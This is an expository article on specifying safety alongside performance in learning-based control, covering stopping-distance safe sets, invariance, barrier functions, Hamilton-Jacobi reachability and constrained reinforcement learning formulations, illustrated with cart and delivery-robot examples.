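# Safe-set constraints in learning-based control: how safety is specified alongside performance

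## Control problems and what a specification must say

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to steer systems that change over time, such as the temperature of a room, the altitude of an aircraft or the joints of a robot arm. A controller is the program or device that does the steering. In learning-based control, part of the controller, or of the knowledge behind it, comes from data. People who commission such a controller usually have a goal they want it to reach at low cost and a list of situations that must never occur, even if allowing them would make the goal cheaper or faster to reach. Safe-set constraints make that prohibition precise enough for a proof by naming a set of states in which the controller can always keep the system. Control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) both work on combining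 the goal and the prohibition in one problem.

### State, input, dynamics and policy

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the controller's actions, determines what the system does next. For a cart that rolls toward a wall at up to 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², distance from the wall and speed are enough. Distance alone is not, because a parked cart and a rolling cart can both be 3 m from the wall now but will be in different places a second later.

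The *input* is the quantity the controller sets, here the braking. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state x and input u into the next state, x⁺ = f(x, u). For a cart 3 m from the wall at 2 m/s, a tenth of a second of full braking changes the state to 2.81 m and 1.8 m/s. Real systems also slip, shake and meet gusts of wind, so *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) adds a random disturbance w and writes the dynamics as f(x, u, w).

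A *policy*, or control law, is a rule that gives an input for every state. *Feedback* means measuring the state at each step and applying the policy to the measurement. In *open-loop control*, the designer instead fixes the whole sequence of inputs beforehand.

### Regulation as a sum of costs

To regulate a system is to bring its state to a target and hold it there. Engineers usually express this objective as a *cost*, with a charge at every step for being away from the target and another for the effort spent. The best policy is the one with the lowest total. Over N steps the total is

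J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + ℓ_N(x_N),

where ℓ is the charge per step and ℓ_N a final charge for where the system ends up.

If the dynamics are linear and the charges are quadratic and summed over infinitely many steps, the problem can be solved exactly. The best policy is a fixed linear function of the state, called the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. In the smallest example, the state x and the input u are single numbers, with x⁺ = x + u, a charge of x² + u² per step and a target of zero.

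Suppose that the lowest total cost from x is Px² for some number P. Whatever the controller does now, it pays x² + u² and then faces the lowest cost from x + u, so

Px² = min over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −P/(1 + P)·x. Substituting this into the equation gives P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is P = 1.618. The optimal rule is therefore u = −0.618x. From x = 10, the first move is −6.18, which brings the state to 3.82, and the second is −2.36, which brings it to 1.46. The total cost is 1.618 × 100, or 161.8. With several state variables, P becomes a matrix that solves what is called the Riccati equation.

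The same example shows why feedback is useful. Suppose the first move partly fails and leaves the state at 5 instead of 3.82. An open-loop controller still applies the planned −2.36 and the moves after it, so the state ends up permanently 1.18 away from the target. The feedback rule applies −3.09 from the new state, and the error shrinks toward zero as before.

If each move is limited to 2 in either direction, the system cannot make the move of −6.18 that the rule still gives from x = 10. The derivation allowed any u, so its result holds only where the resulting move is permitted, which is for states within 3.24 of the target. Further out, both the rule and the cost formula are wrong. In this tiny system, cutting every oversized move down to 2 happens to be optimal. The state then goes 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0.76, and the lowest achievable cost rises from 161.8 to about 238.5.

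A designer might hope to avoid the separate limit by making effort more expensive. With a charge of x² + 20u² the optimal rule becomes u = −0.2x, and the first move from 10 is exactly −2. But from 11 it is −2.2, which breaks the limit again, and close to the target the controller is needlessly timid. It needs 21 steps to get from 10 to within 0.1 of zero, where the trimmed rule needs 8. A weight in a cost sets a rate of exchange between error and effort at every state, while a limit has no effect until the system reaches it. (Penalties that start only at the limit come closer, though they too put a price on what should be ruled out.)

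Trimming a controller's commands to fit the actuator limits can go badly wrong in larger systems. In *Linear quadratic and model predictive control*, Johansson (2018) simulates a Cessna Citation that flies at 128.2 m/s and has to descend by 10 m. The elevator, the surface that tips the nose up or down, can turn at most 15° either way and at most 30° per second, and the pitch should stay within 20° for passenger comfort. An LQR design that ignored these limits behaved well in a simulation that also ignored them. When the simulation included the 15° limit, the aircraft oscillated widely and violated the comfort limit. When it also included the limit on turning speed, the aircraft became unstable. This was one tuning of one aircraft, and a gentler design might have managed the descent, but LQR provides no way to specify the 15° limit as a constraint.

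A fuller specification is therefore to minimise J subject to the dynamics and the limits on the input and state. A state x is acceptable when h(x) ≥ 0, where the function h measures how much room is left. For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall.

### Safety and liveness

The usual way of sorting requirements comes from computer science. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) deals with programs in which several processes run at once, so events can occur in too many orders to test them all. The proofs needed two kinds of statement, *safety* properties (something will not happen) and *liveness* properties (something must happen). In one example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them and another takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds b. Two processes that never do anything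 satisfy this property, so safety alone is a poor description of a working program. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They modeled a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

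To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P, and let L contain P together with every run outside S. S is a safety property, and any run in both S and L is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to a run in L. If a beginning can be extended to a run in P, that run is also in L. If it can't, all its extensions are outside S and therefore in L.

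The theorem covers only requirements that a single run meets or fails by itself, which excludes a demand such as "fewer than one collision in a million runs". Under these definitions, one crash in a test log refutes a safety claim, but no finite log can refute the claim that the cart will eventually arrive. Adding a deadline, as in "arrives within 20 seconds", makes that claim a safety property, because there is then an identifiable moment at which it fails.

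Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof, a difference that Alpern and Schneider (1986) set out to explain formally in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. An invariance argument proves safety by showing that a condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. Liveness needs a well-foundedness argument, which relies on some quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever.

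Safety and liveness both have counterparts in control theory. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) identifies safety with the *invariance* of a set, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside the set never leaves it, and treats *asymptotic stability*, roughly convergence to a target, as a liveness property. The standard tool for showing convergence is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls until the system reaches its target. In the example above, 1.618x² is such a function, and the LQR rule cuts it by 85% at each step. Barrier functions are the corresponding tool for safety. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) calls both kinds *certificate functions*, meaning functions that satisfy certain inequalities that imply the property.

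The translation is slightly imprecise. Asymptotic stability also requires a system that starts near its target to stay near it, which is a safety property by the computer scientists' definition. Their definition also allows any conceivable continuation, whereas a cart can follow only those its brakes permit. A cart moving at 2 m/s towards a wall half a metre away has not yet hit it, but needs a full metre to stop, so a safe set must exclude states like this as well as the collisions themselves.

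On this reading, Ames and colleagues argue that safety has received much less attention than liveness in control theory, and the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is an example. An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero, so any policy with a finite LQR cost drives the state to the target. A finite cost therefore ensures liveness, but safety must be specified separately.

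Safety and performance requirements can conflict. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) expresses them as two sets, one that the state must not leave and another to which it should converge. Its main example is adaptive cruise control, where the car should drive at the speed its driver has chosen and keep a safe distance from the car in front. When the car in front is slower than the chosen speed, no controller can do both for long, so the specification must also determine which requirement gives way, which in this paper is the chosen speed. Even without such a conflict, a controller can satisfy every safety constraint and still let the system come to rest away from its target, a problem that Reis and Aguiar (2024) analyse for controllers based on quadratic programs in *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in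 the Quadratic Program Framework*.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses its own terms for most of these ideas. A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions (the inputs), a *reward* for each step, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In Brunke and colleagues' conversion, random dynamics correspond to transition probabilities, and a cost corresponds to a discounted reward with its sign reversed. With γ = 1, the LQR rule starting from x = 10 earns a return of −161.8. The basic process has no separate way to specify prohibitions, so they have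 to go into the reward or an extension of the framework.

### What may be learned

Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics, the cost and the constraints each into a part the designer knows beforehand and a part that must be learned from data. Learning can therefore involve any of the three, and an error has different consequences in each.

The *model* of the dynamics may be inaccurate, for instance when a robot picks up a load of unknown mass. For the cart, suppose that data from a dry floor give a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², but today's floor permits only 1.5 m/s². The cart then needs 1.33 m to stop from full speed, but a controller that relies on the model allows only 1 m.

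Learning can also produce the *policy* directly, with or without a model. A neural network may bring the cart to its mark in every training run and have a low average cost, but still brake late in a state that training rarely visited. Some designs leave such a policy unchanged and pass its actions through a safety filter, which changes only the unsafe ones.

A network can also serve as the *certificate*, assigning each state a number that should be negative wherever the controller can no longer prevent a failure. It is only a candidate until someone proves that it satisfies the required inequalities over the whole region. Errors in the network can admit states from which the cart cannot stop, or exclude harmless states and needlessly reduce the cart's performance.

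The *constraint* may also come from data, for example when a camera estimates where the wall is. If the estimate puts the wall 30 cm too far away, the cart can hit it even if the model, the policy and the certificate are all correct.

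## From forbidden states to a safe set

The condition h(x) ≥ 0 applies only to the current state, so the cart still satisfies it when it is half a metre from the wall at 2 m/s and can no longer stop in time. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

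A controller that enforces only this condition reacts too late. Suppose the cart is rolling at 2 m/s and the controller brakes only if it predicts that the cart would otherwise be past the wall a tenth of a second later. The cart starts to brake less than 20 cm from the wall and hits it at about 1.8 m/s or more. The controller needs a condition that, once satisfied, it can keep satisfying.

### The cart's stopping distance

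Let d be the gap between the cart and the wall, v the speed toward the wall and a the strongest braking available. Full braking stops the cart after v/a seconds. The speed falls evenly from v to zero in that time, so its average is v/2 and the cart travels v²/(2a). With a = 2 m/s², the cart needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and 4 m to stop from 4 m/s, because the distance grows with the square of the speed.

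No other use of the brakes stops the cart in a shorter distance, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

d ≥ v²/(2a).

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, gives the same condition for any object with limited acceleration in front of a wall. To show how little the position alone guarantees, Kim starts the object at the wall, moving into it at the speed of light. The position satisfies the constraint only for that instant.

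Whether a state is in the safe set therefore depends on both position and speed. The cart may move at up to 1.41 m/s when it is half a metre from the wall, and at up to 1 m/s when it is a quarter of a metre away. On a plot of gaps up to 1 m and speeds up to 2 m/s, a third of the area consists of states that are allowed now but from which the cart can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

Forbidding a wider strip in front of the wall does not remove the problem. If the designer bans the last metre, a cart 1.2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s satisfies the new constraint but is bound to violate it, because it cannot stop until it is 0.2 m from the wall. The strip does prevent collisions, because it is as wide as the stopping distance from top speed, but it also excludes a cart moving at 0.1 m/s that could stop within 2.5 mm.

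### Invariant sets and the largest safe set

A set is *forward invariant* if no trajectory leaves it, and Ames and colleagues identify safety with this property. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022) that forward invariance is a property of the system together with its controller. The states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form a forward-invariant set if the cart brakes fully whenever it reaches the edge of the set, but not if it keeps rolling. A set is *control invariant* if at least one permitted policy makes it forward invariant. A safe set is a control-invariant set that contains no forbidden state.

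*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) points out that a robot cannot check infinitely many future steps. Invariance makes this unnecessary. In discrete time, it is enough that every state in the set has a permitted input that keeps the next state in the set, because such an input then exists at every later step too.

Finding some safe set is usually easy. A parked cart can stay parked, so the parked states short of the wall are a safe set. But Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return a robot that does nothing, and recall self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not merge safely onto a moderately busy highway.

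Larger safe sets take more work to construct. One method takes the states where a Lyapunov function is below some level. Hobbs and colleagues do this for an object whose position, velocity and acceleration must all stay between −1 and 1. The resulting ellipse covers about three quarters of the states from which the object could respect the limits forever.

The union of two safe sets is also safe, because the controller can apply the policy for whichever set contains the state. The union of all safe sets is therefore a safe set that contains every other safe set. It is called the *maximal safe set* or *viability kernel*. For the cart, it consists of all states with d ≥ v²/(2a).

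Disturbances make the safe set smaller. A *robust* control-invariant set requires a policy that keeps the state inside the set for every disturbance within stated bounds. If the floor may allow between 1.5 and 2 m/s² of braking, the cart at full speed must keep 1.33 m of stopping distance, which is what it needs at 1.5 m/s², even when the floor is dry.

### Nagumo's boundary condition

Nagumo's theorem of 1942 lets us prove forward invariance by checking only the boundary of a set, instead of following every trajectory for infinite time. This is enough because a continuous trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary, so only the direction of motion there matters. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) interprets the theorem geometrically. A closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity everywhere on its boundary points into the set or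 along the boundary.

In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change, ẋ = F(x, u). Suppose that the set consists of the states with b(x) ≥ 0, for some smooth function b. Nagumo's condition for a policy π is then

∇b(x) · F(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 wherever b(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇b contains the slope of b in each state variable, so the left-hand side is the rate at which b changes as the system moves. The condition is that b must not decrease where it is zero. For control invariance, some permitted input must satisfy this condition at each boundary point. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses this version for sets described by a neural network. Such sets can have corners, where b has no single gradient, so the proof uses the *tangent cone*, which consists of all directions that lead into the set or along its edge.

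The theorem requires the gradient of b to be nonzero on the boundary of the set. For instance, the set x ≤ 0 can be written as b(x) ≥ 0 with b(x) = −x³, but this b has zero slope at x = 0, so the inequality holds there even for a state that moves steadily to the right and leaves the set. The theorem also requires that the dynamics allow only one trajectory from each state. Under ẋ = 2√|x|, the velocity at x = 0 is zero, which satisfies the inequality, but the trajectory x = t² starts there and leaves the set.

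The cart's constraint set is not safe because it fails the condition. Its margin is d, which shrinks at the rate v however hard the cart brakes, so no input can satisfy the inequality at the wall when v is above zero. The candidate b = d − v²/(2a) changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a) under a braking of u. For a moving cart, this rate is zero under full braking and negative under any weaker braking. Full braking is therefore the only safe input for a moving cart at the edge of the safe set, and it keeps the cart on that edge until it stops at the wall.

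This gentle arrival is typical. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) proves, under smoothness assumptions, that a trajectory that only just obeys a constraint touches the constraint's boundary tangentially. The paper finds the edge of the safe set by starting at these points of contact and running the dynamics backward. The cart's point of contact is d = 0 and v = 0. Under full braking, t seconds before contact, its speed was a·t and the gap was a·t²/2. Eliminating t gives d = v²/(2a) again.

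In discrete time, a boundary check is not enough, because a state well inside the set can jump across the boundary in one step. Even in continuous time, the condition does not restrict motion inside the set until the state reaches the boundary. Control barrier functions also limit how fast b may fall while the state is inside the set.

### The safety value function

A state either belongs to the maximal safe set or does not. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain how to turn this yes-or-no question into one about a number, which optimal control can then compute. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best to stay safe:

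V(x) = sup over controls of min over τ ≥ 0 of h(x(τ)).

Here x(τ) is the state after τ seconds, and sup, the supremum, is the highest value that permitted controls can reach or approach. For the cart, the best control is full braking and the gap is smallest when the cart stops, so V = d − v²/(2a). At 3 m and 2 m/s, V is 2 m. At 0.5 m and the same speed, V is −0.5 m, because the equations of motion don't treat the wall as solid and the cart stops half a metre beyond it.

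*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. If V(x) ≥ 0 and some control attains the supremum, that control keeps h from ever becoming negative. The rest of that control does the same from every later state on the trajectory, so V is at least zero there too and the set is control invariant. If V(x) < 0, every control leads from x to a forbidden state, so no safe set can contain x. The set does not depend on the scale chosen for h. For example, replacing the distance with its cube changes V but not its sign.

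In discrete time V satisfies an equation that Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, call the safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest that comes later. The safety equation has the same structure as the earlier one for the linear quadratic regulator, except that it takes the minimum of present and later margins instead of adding present and later costs. It also has unwanted solutions. For example, a function equal to −10 everywhere satisfies it if h never falls below −10. V is the largest solution, and it can be found by starting from V = h and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, which extends the look-ahead by one step each time.

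Stopping the computation early can be dangerous because an unsafe state may still look safe. For a cart 0.9 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, the initial value is 0.9 m. With a look-ahead of half a second, the value drops to 0.15 m, which still seems safe. With a look-ahead of one second or more, it is −0.1 m, meaning the cart cannot avoid hitting the wall.

The continuous-time version is a *Hamilton–Jacobi equation*, a type of partial differential equation from mechanics and optimal control. Let V(x, t) be the best achievable smallest margin between time t and a final time T. Wang and colleagues give the equation as

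min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V · F(x, u), h(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = h(x).

Neither term in the braces may be negative, and at least one must be zero. If the second is zero, the smallest margin is the present one; if the first is zero, the smallest margin occurs later and V stays constant along the best trajectory. As the horizon grows, V converges to the function V(x) above and ∂V/∂t disappears. The cart's formula satisfies the resulting equation, because the largest possible value of ∇V · F is zero, at full braking, and h − V = v²/(2a) is never negative. V can have creases where it has no gradient, for example where two walls are equally close, and mathematicians use a generalised notion of solution (a *viscosity solution*) to cover them.

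With disturbances, the problem becomes a game in which the controller maximises the smallest margin and the disturbance, treated as an opponent, minimises it. Bansal and colleagues let the opponent respond to the controller's current input, so the result holds in the worst case. In their example, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart, with one as the controller and the other as the disturbance. The states to avoid include those where the aircraft are more than five miles apart but the other aircraft could still force a violation.

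Much of the literature computes these doomed states rather than the safe ones. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines the *backward-reachable tube* as the states from which the system will enter the failure set even under the best permitted control. "Tube" means that failure at any time counts. A calculation that considered only the final moment would miss a drone's collision with an obstacle if the drone had passed through it by then.

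### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

For most systems, V has no known formula. The standard numerical method stores V at every point of a grid over the state space and works backward from V = h. With 100 points per axis, the cart's two state variables require 10,000 points, but six variables would require a trillion.

In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) timed such a solver on a desktop processor. A three-dimensional grid with 100 points per axis took 0.56 seconds, and a four-dimensional grid with 60 points per axis took 19 seconds. A six-dimensional grid took 24 hours with only 25 points per axis, which puts neighbouring points 42 cm apart over a range of 10 m. In their experience, six dimensions is the practical limit on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. A seventh axis of 25 points would bring the grid to 6.1 billion points. One copy of V would then take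 up 24 GB at four bytes per number, and the solver needs the old values while it writes the new ones. *From Space to Time* (2025) also considers grids unsuitable beyond five or six state variables.

Faster hardware has mostly changed what is possible below that limit. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that recomputes a three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times per second. At that speed, a vehicle could update its safe set when the road turns slippery, whereas earlier work computed the set once beforehand. A four-dimensional problem with 31 points per axis takes 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per axis, it has about seven times as many points but takes 13 times as long, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen state that their solver does not change the exponential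 growth with dimension.

Some larger systems can be split into parts, which greatly reduces the number of grid points. Two four-dimensional grids with 25 points per axis have 781,250 points together, while a single eight-dimensional grid has 153 billion. Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition method that handles a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor near hover. If the parts still depend on each other, engineers can treat the variables that link them as disturbances. The resulting safe set is valid but smaller than the maximal one. Neural networks can approximate V in still higher dimensions, though their errors are harder to bound.

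Hobbs and colleagues instead test one state at a time, without computing V, by simulating a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, from that state. If the system obeys the constraints throughout and ends in a small set already known to be safe, such as standing still, the starting state is safe too. The states that pass form the maximal safe set only if the backup policy is the best one available. If a car could also swerve, testing only full braking would rule out states from which it could escape by swerving.

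### What people specify and what follows from it

A person can choose what to forbid, but cannot choose the maximal safe set. It follows from h, the dynamics, the control limits and the conditions of operation, and it changes when any of them does:

| Specification | Gap needed at top speed |
|---|---|
| Top speed 2 m/s, braking 2 m/s², h = d | 1 m |
| Same, but the floor permits only 1.5 m/s² | 1.33 m |
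| Same as the first, but top speed 4 m/s | 4 m |
| Same as the first, but the cart must stay 0.5 m from the wall, h = d − 0.5 | 1.5 m |

Kim separates the physical facts in such a list from the design choices. The dynamics and control limits are properties of the machine, which the designer can only describe, accurately or not. Assuming unlimited braking makes almost any gap look sufficient, but the resulting controller calls for more braking than the brakes can deliver. The designer chooses h and the domain where the safety claim should hold. If the claim fails because a vehicle might arrive too fast to stop, a speed limit can exclude those states, provided that something enforces it.

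Engineers who work on self-driving cars call the stated conditions of use the *operational design domain*. It can include the types of road, the weather, the time of day and assumptions about how other road users behave. Hsu and colleagues use it to answer the objection that safety guarantees aim at an impossible "absolute safety". In their view, a guarantee identifies conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failures. This answers the objection logically, but someone still has to make sure that the conditions hold.

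Oh and colleagues compare the domain to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. They specify one in full for a driving assistant in a racing simulator. The car is a BMW Z4 GT3 on the Silverstone circuit, with Mazda MX-5s as opponents, ideal weather, an air temperature of 26 °C, no wind and no tyre wear. The controls are steering, throttle and brake within fixed ranges. The margin h is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest opponent, whichever is smaller. A wet track is outside this domain. If the car spins on the dry track without leaving it or touching an opponent, it remains inside the domain and never enters the failure set.

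## Hard constraints, budgets, probabilities and penalties

Even when the maximal safe set is known, the designer must decide whether a higher reward can ever justify some risk of failure. Reinforcement learning researchers specify safety alongside reward in four main ways: they penalise violations, limit the expected amount of violation, limit its probability, or rule it out altogether. They usually maximise a return and use the word "cost" only for safety violations. In the formulas below, r is the reward for a step and c is its safety cost, for example 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere.

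### Two routes and four specifications

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Route A returns 10 and never crashes. Route B returns 12 on average, crashes included, and crashes with probability 0.01. A crash ends the run, so no run contains more than one. The robot may also pick a route at random. If it takes B with probability q, its expected return is 10 + 2q and its crash probability is 0.01q. (Discounting is left out of the example, so γ = 1.)

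A *reward penalty* puts a price λ on each unit of safety cost:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ(r_t − λc_t)].

Route A then scores 10 and route B scores 12 − 0.01λ, so B scores higher at every penalty below 200. A penalty of 150 is about 15 times what a whole run is worth, but B still scores 10.5. The threshold also rises with B's reward. If B returned 13, the penalty would have to exceed 300 for A to score higher. Kim calls controllers trained this way "safety-informed" rather than safe, because the penalty discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out.

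A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, keeps the two quantities apart and gives the safety cost a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗr_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗc_t] ≤ d.

With a budget of 0.005 expected crashes per run, q can be at most 0.5. The best policy takes route B half the time and has an expected return of 11.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a run ever enters the failure set:

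maximise E[Σ γᵗr_t] subject to P(h(s_t) < 0 for some t) ≤ p.

With p = 0.005, the answer is again an even mixture of the two routes.

The fourth formulation is the *safety-critical Markov decision process*, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define by the constraint

P(h(s_t) ≥ 0 for all t) = 1.

Only route A satisfies the constraint, because taking route B on even one trip in a million would leave some chance of a crash. In general, a policy meets this constraint if the system starts in the maximal safe set and the policy has no chance of taking it outside that set.

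| Specification | Choice | Return | Expected crashes per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 150 per crash | B | 12 | 10,000 |
| Penalty of 250 per crash | A | 10 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.005 expected crashes | A and B, half the time each | 11 | 5,000 |
| Crash probability of at most 0.005 | A and B, half the time each | 11 | 5,000 |
| No crash, with probability one | A | 10 | 0 |

### Why the right price is not enough

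No penalty in the table produces the return of 11. The *Lagrangian*, a standard device for constrained optimisation, shows why. It charges a price λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, for each unit by which the policy exceeds the budget, and pays the same price for each unit left over:

L(q, λ) = 10 + 2q − λ(0.01q − 0.005).

When λ is below 200, L is highest at q = 1, where it equals 12 − 0.005λ. When λ is above 200, L is highest at q = 0, where it equals 10 + 0.005λ. The lowest of these maxima is 11, at λ = 200, and it equals the best return under the budget. The correct multiplier is therefore also the penalty at which the preferred route changes.

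With a multiplier of 200, the terms containing q cancel, so L is 11 for every q. A, B and their mixtures therefore score the same in the penalised problem, although B breaks the budget and A's return is 1 lower than the budget allows. The multiplier would also be 200 for any other budget strictly between 0 and 0.01, so it doesn't indicate how often the robot may take route B.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but under a budget, every policy that does not randomise may be suboptimal. The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

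*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can guarantee that a learner finds this policy.

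According to the blog post, a car or website that decides by chance also raises questions of accountability and explanation. If the robot must use the same route every time, a budget of 0.005 leaves only route A.

Fixed penalties remain popular because they fit into ordinary training software. *Position* (2025), which favours constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that fixed penalties are often an adequate baseline and that constrained solvers may oscillate or diverge. It argues that this convenience does not justify treating a non-negotiable requirement as a trade-off. Penalties can also be hard to tune. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, it violated the safety constraint by a wide margin,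 and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn reward.

### Expected counts, probabilities and tails

The budget and the chance constraint are equivalent in the two-route example only because a run can contain at most one crash. Suppose that when route B goes wrong, the robot spends 20 steps in a forbidden flower bed instead of crashing. The probability of a violation on route B is still 0.01, but the expected number of violating steps is 0.2. A chance constraint of 0.005 permits B in half of runs, while a budget of 0.005 steps permits it in 2.5% of runs.

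Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general relation:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violations].

A small budget therefore also bounds the probability of failure, which is usually lower than the bound. This argument holds only if the count is undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain crash at step 600 adds only 0.0024 to the expected cost and fits within a budget of 0.005. The inequality is also useless for budgets of 1 or more, such as the limit of 25 common in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks.

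The chance constraint above is *joint* because it covers the whole run. Limiting the risk at each step separately is much weaker. If every step has an independent 1% risk of failure, a run of 100 steps fails with probability 63%.

Chance constraints can also reward deliberate failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a controller can either do nothing, which takes no effort but always fails, or make an attempt, which takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest average effort makes the attempt only half the time, even though always making it would raise the probability of success to 50%.

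The same thing happened in their simulations of a robot that had to reach a target with probability 0.6 while moving as little as possible. In a setting with a narrow gap between obstacles, the standard controller had an average cost of 9.46 over all runs. Failed runs averaged only 0.68 because the robot stayed near the start, while successful runs averaged 16.23 because it took long, cautious routes. Schmid and colleagues argue that the controller should minimise the cost of successful runs only, since the fuel use of a crashed aircraft is irrelevant. Their version raised the overall average to 11.39 but lowered the average for successful runs to 14.31. Its failures came from risky manoeuvres near obstacles.

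Ignoring the cost of failed runs would create another bad incentive, because the controller could improve its score by making expensive runs fail. Schmid and colleagues therefore let the controller exclude expensive successful runs from the score too, as long as the runs that still count meet the required probability.

*Risk measures* focus on the worst outcomes instead of the average. The *value at risk* at 5% is the cost that at most 5% of runs exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. If a crash costs 1, route B has a value at risk of 0, because only 1% of its runs crash, and a CVaR of 0.2. If a crash costs 50, the value at risk is still 0 but the CVaR is 10. A limit on CVaR is therefore harder to meet when rare events are worse, though it still permits some of them. *TRC* (2023) presents a method for training under such limits.

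*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) connects these measures with penalties. It adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds its limit. A finite penalty is equivalent to a constraint on value at risk or CVaR, depending on how it is set, and an infinite penalty rules out all violating runs. A large enough finite penalty also guarantees that the policy meets an ordinary budget, but the policy may not use all of it. In the two-route example, any penalty above 200 leads to route A and a return of 10 instead of 11.

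A budget can also apply to every run, as with a battery that must never run out. Wachi and colleagues show that the unspent budget can then be added to the state. Without discounting, it falls by c_t at each step, and it must stay at or above zero. The unspent budget is therefore a margin function, so the methods for finding safe sets apply to the enlarged state.

### Training with a multiplier

Lagrangian methods train under a budget by adjusting the penalty as they go, and developers of language models use them too. The basic procedure repeats four steps:

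1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and safety costs.
2. Change the policy to increase the return minus λ times the safety cost.
3. Compare the average safety cost J_C with the budget d.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a step size.

Suppose the robot starts with λ = 0 and α = 1,000, and always finds the best route for the current λ. It begins with route B, whose crash rate is 0.005 over budget, so λ rises by 5 per round and reaches 200 after 40 rounds. With 1,000 runs per round, the robot will have crashed about 400 times by then. After that, λ moves up and down around 200 and the robot alternates between B and A. Its long-run average crash rate is within the budget, but stopping training at any point yields either A or B.

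Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, the sequence of actions satisfies the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best return, with a gap proportional to the step size, even if no individual policy is close to optimal. They therefore train one policy that takes λ as an extra input, and continue to update λ while the system is in use.

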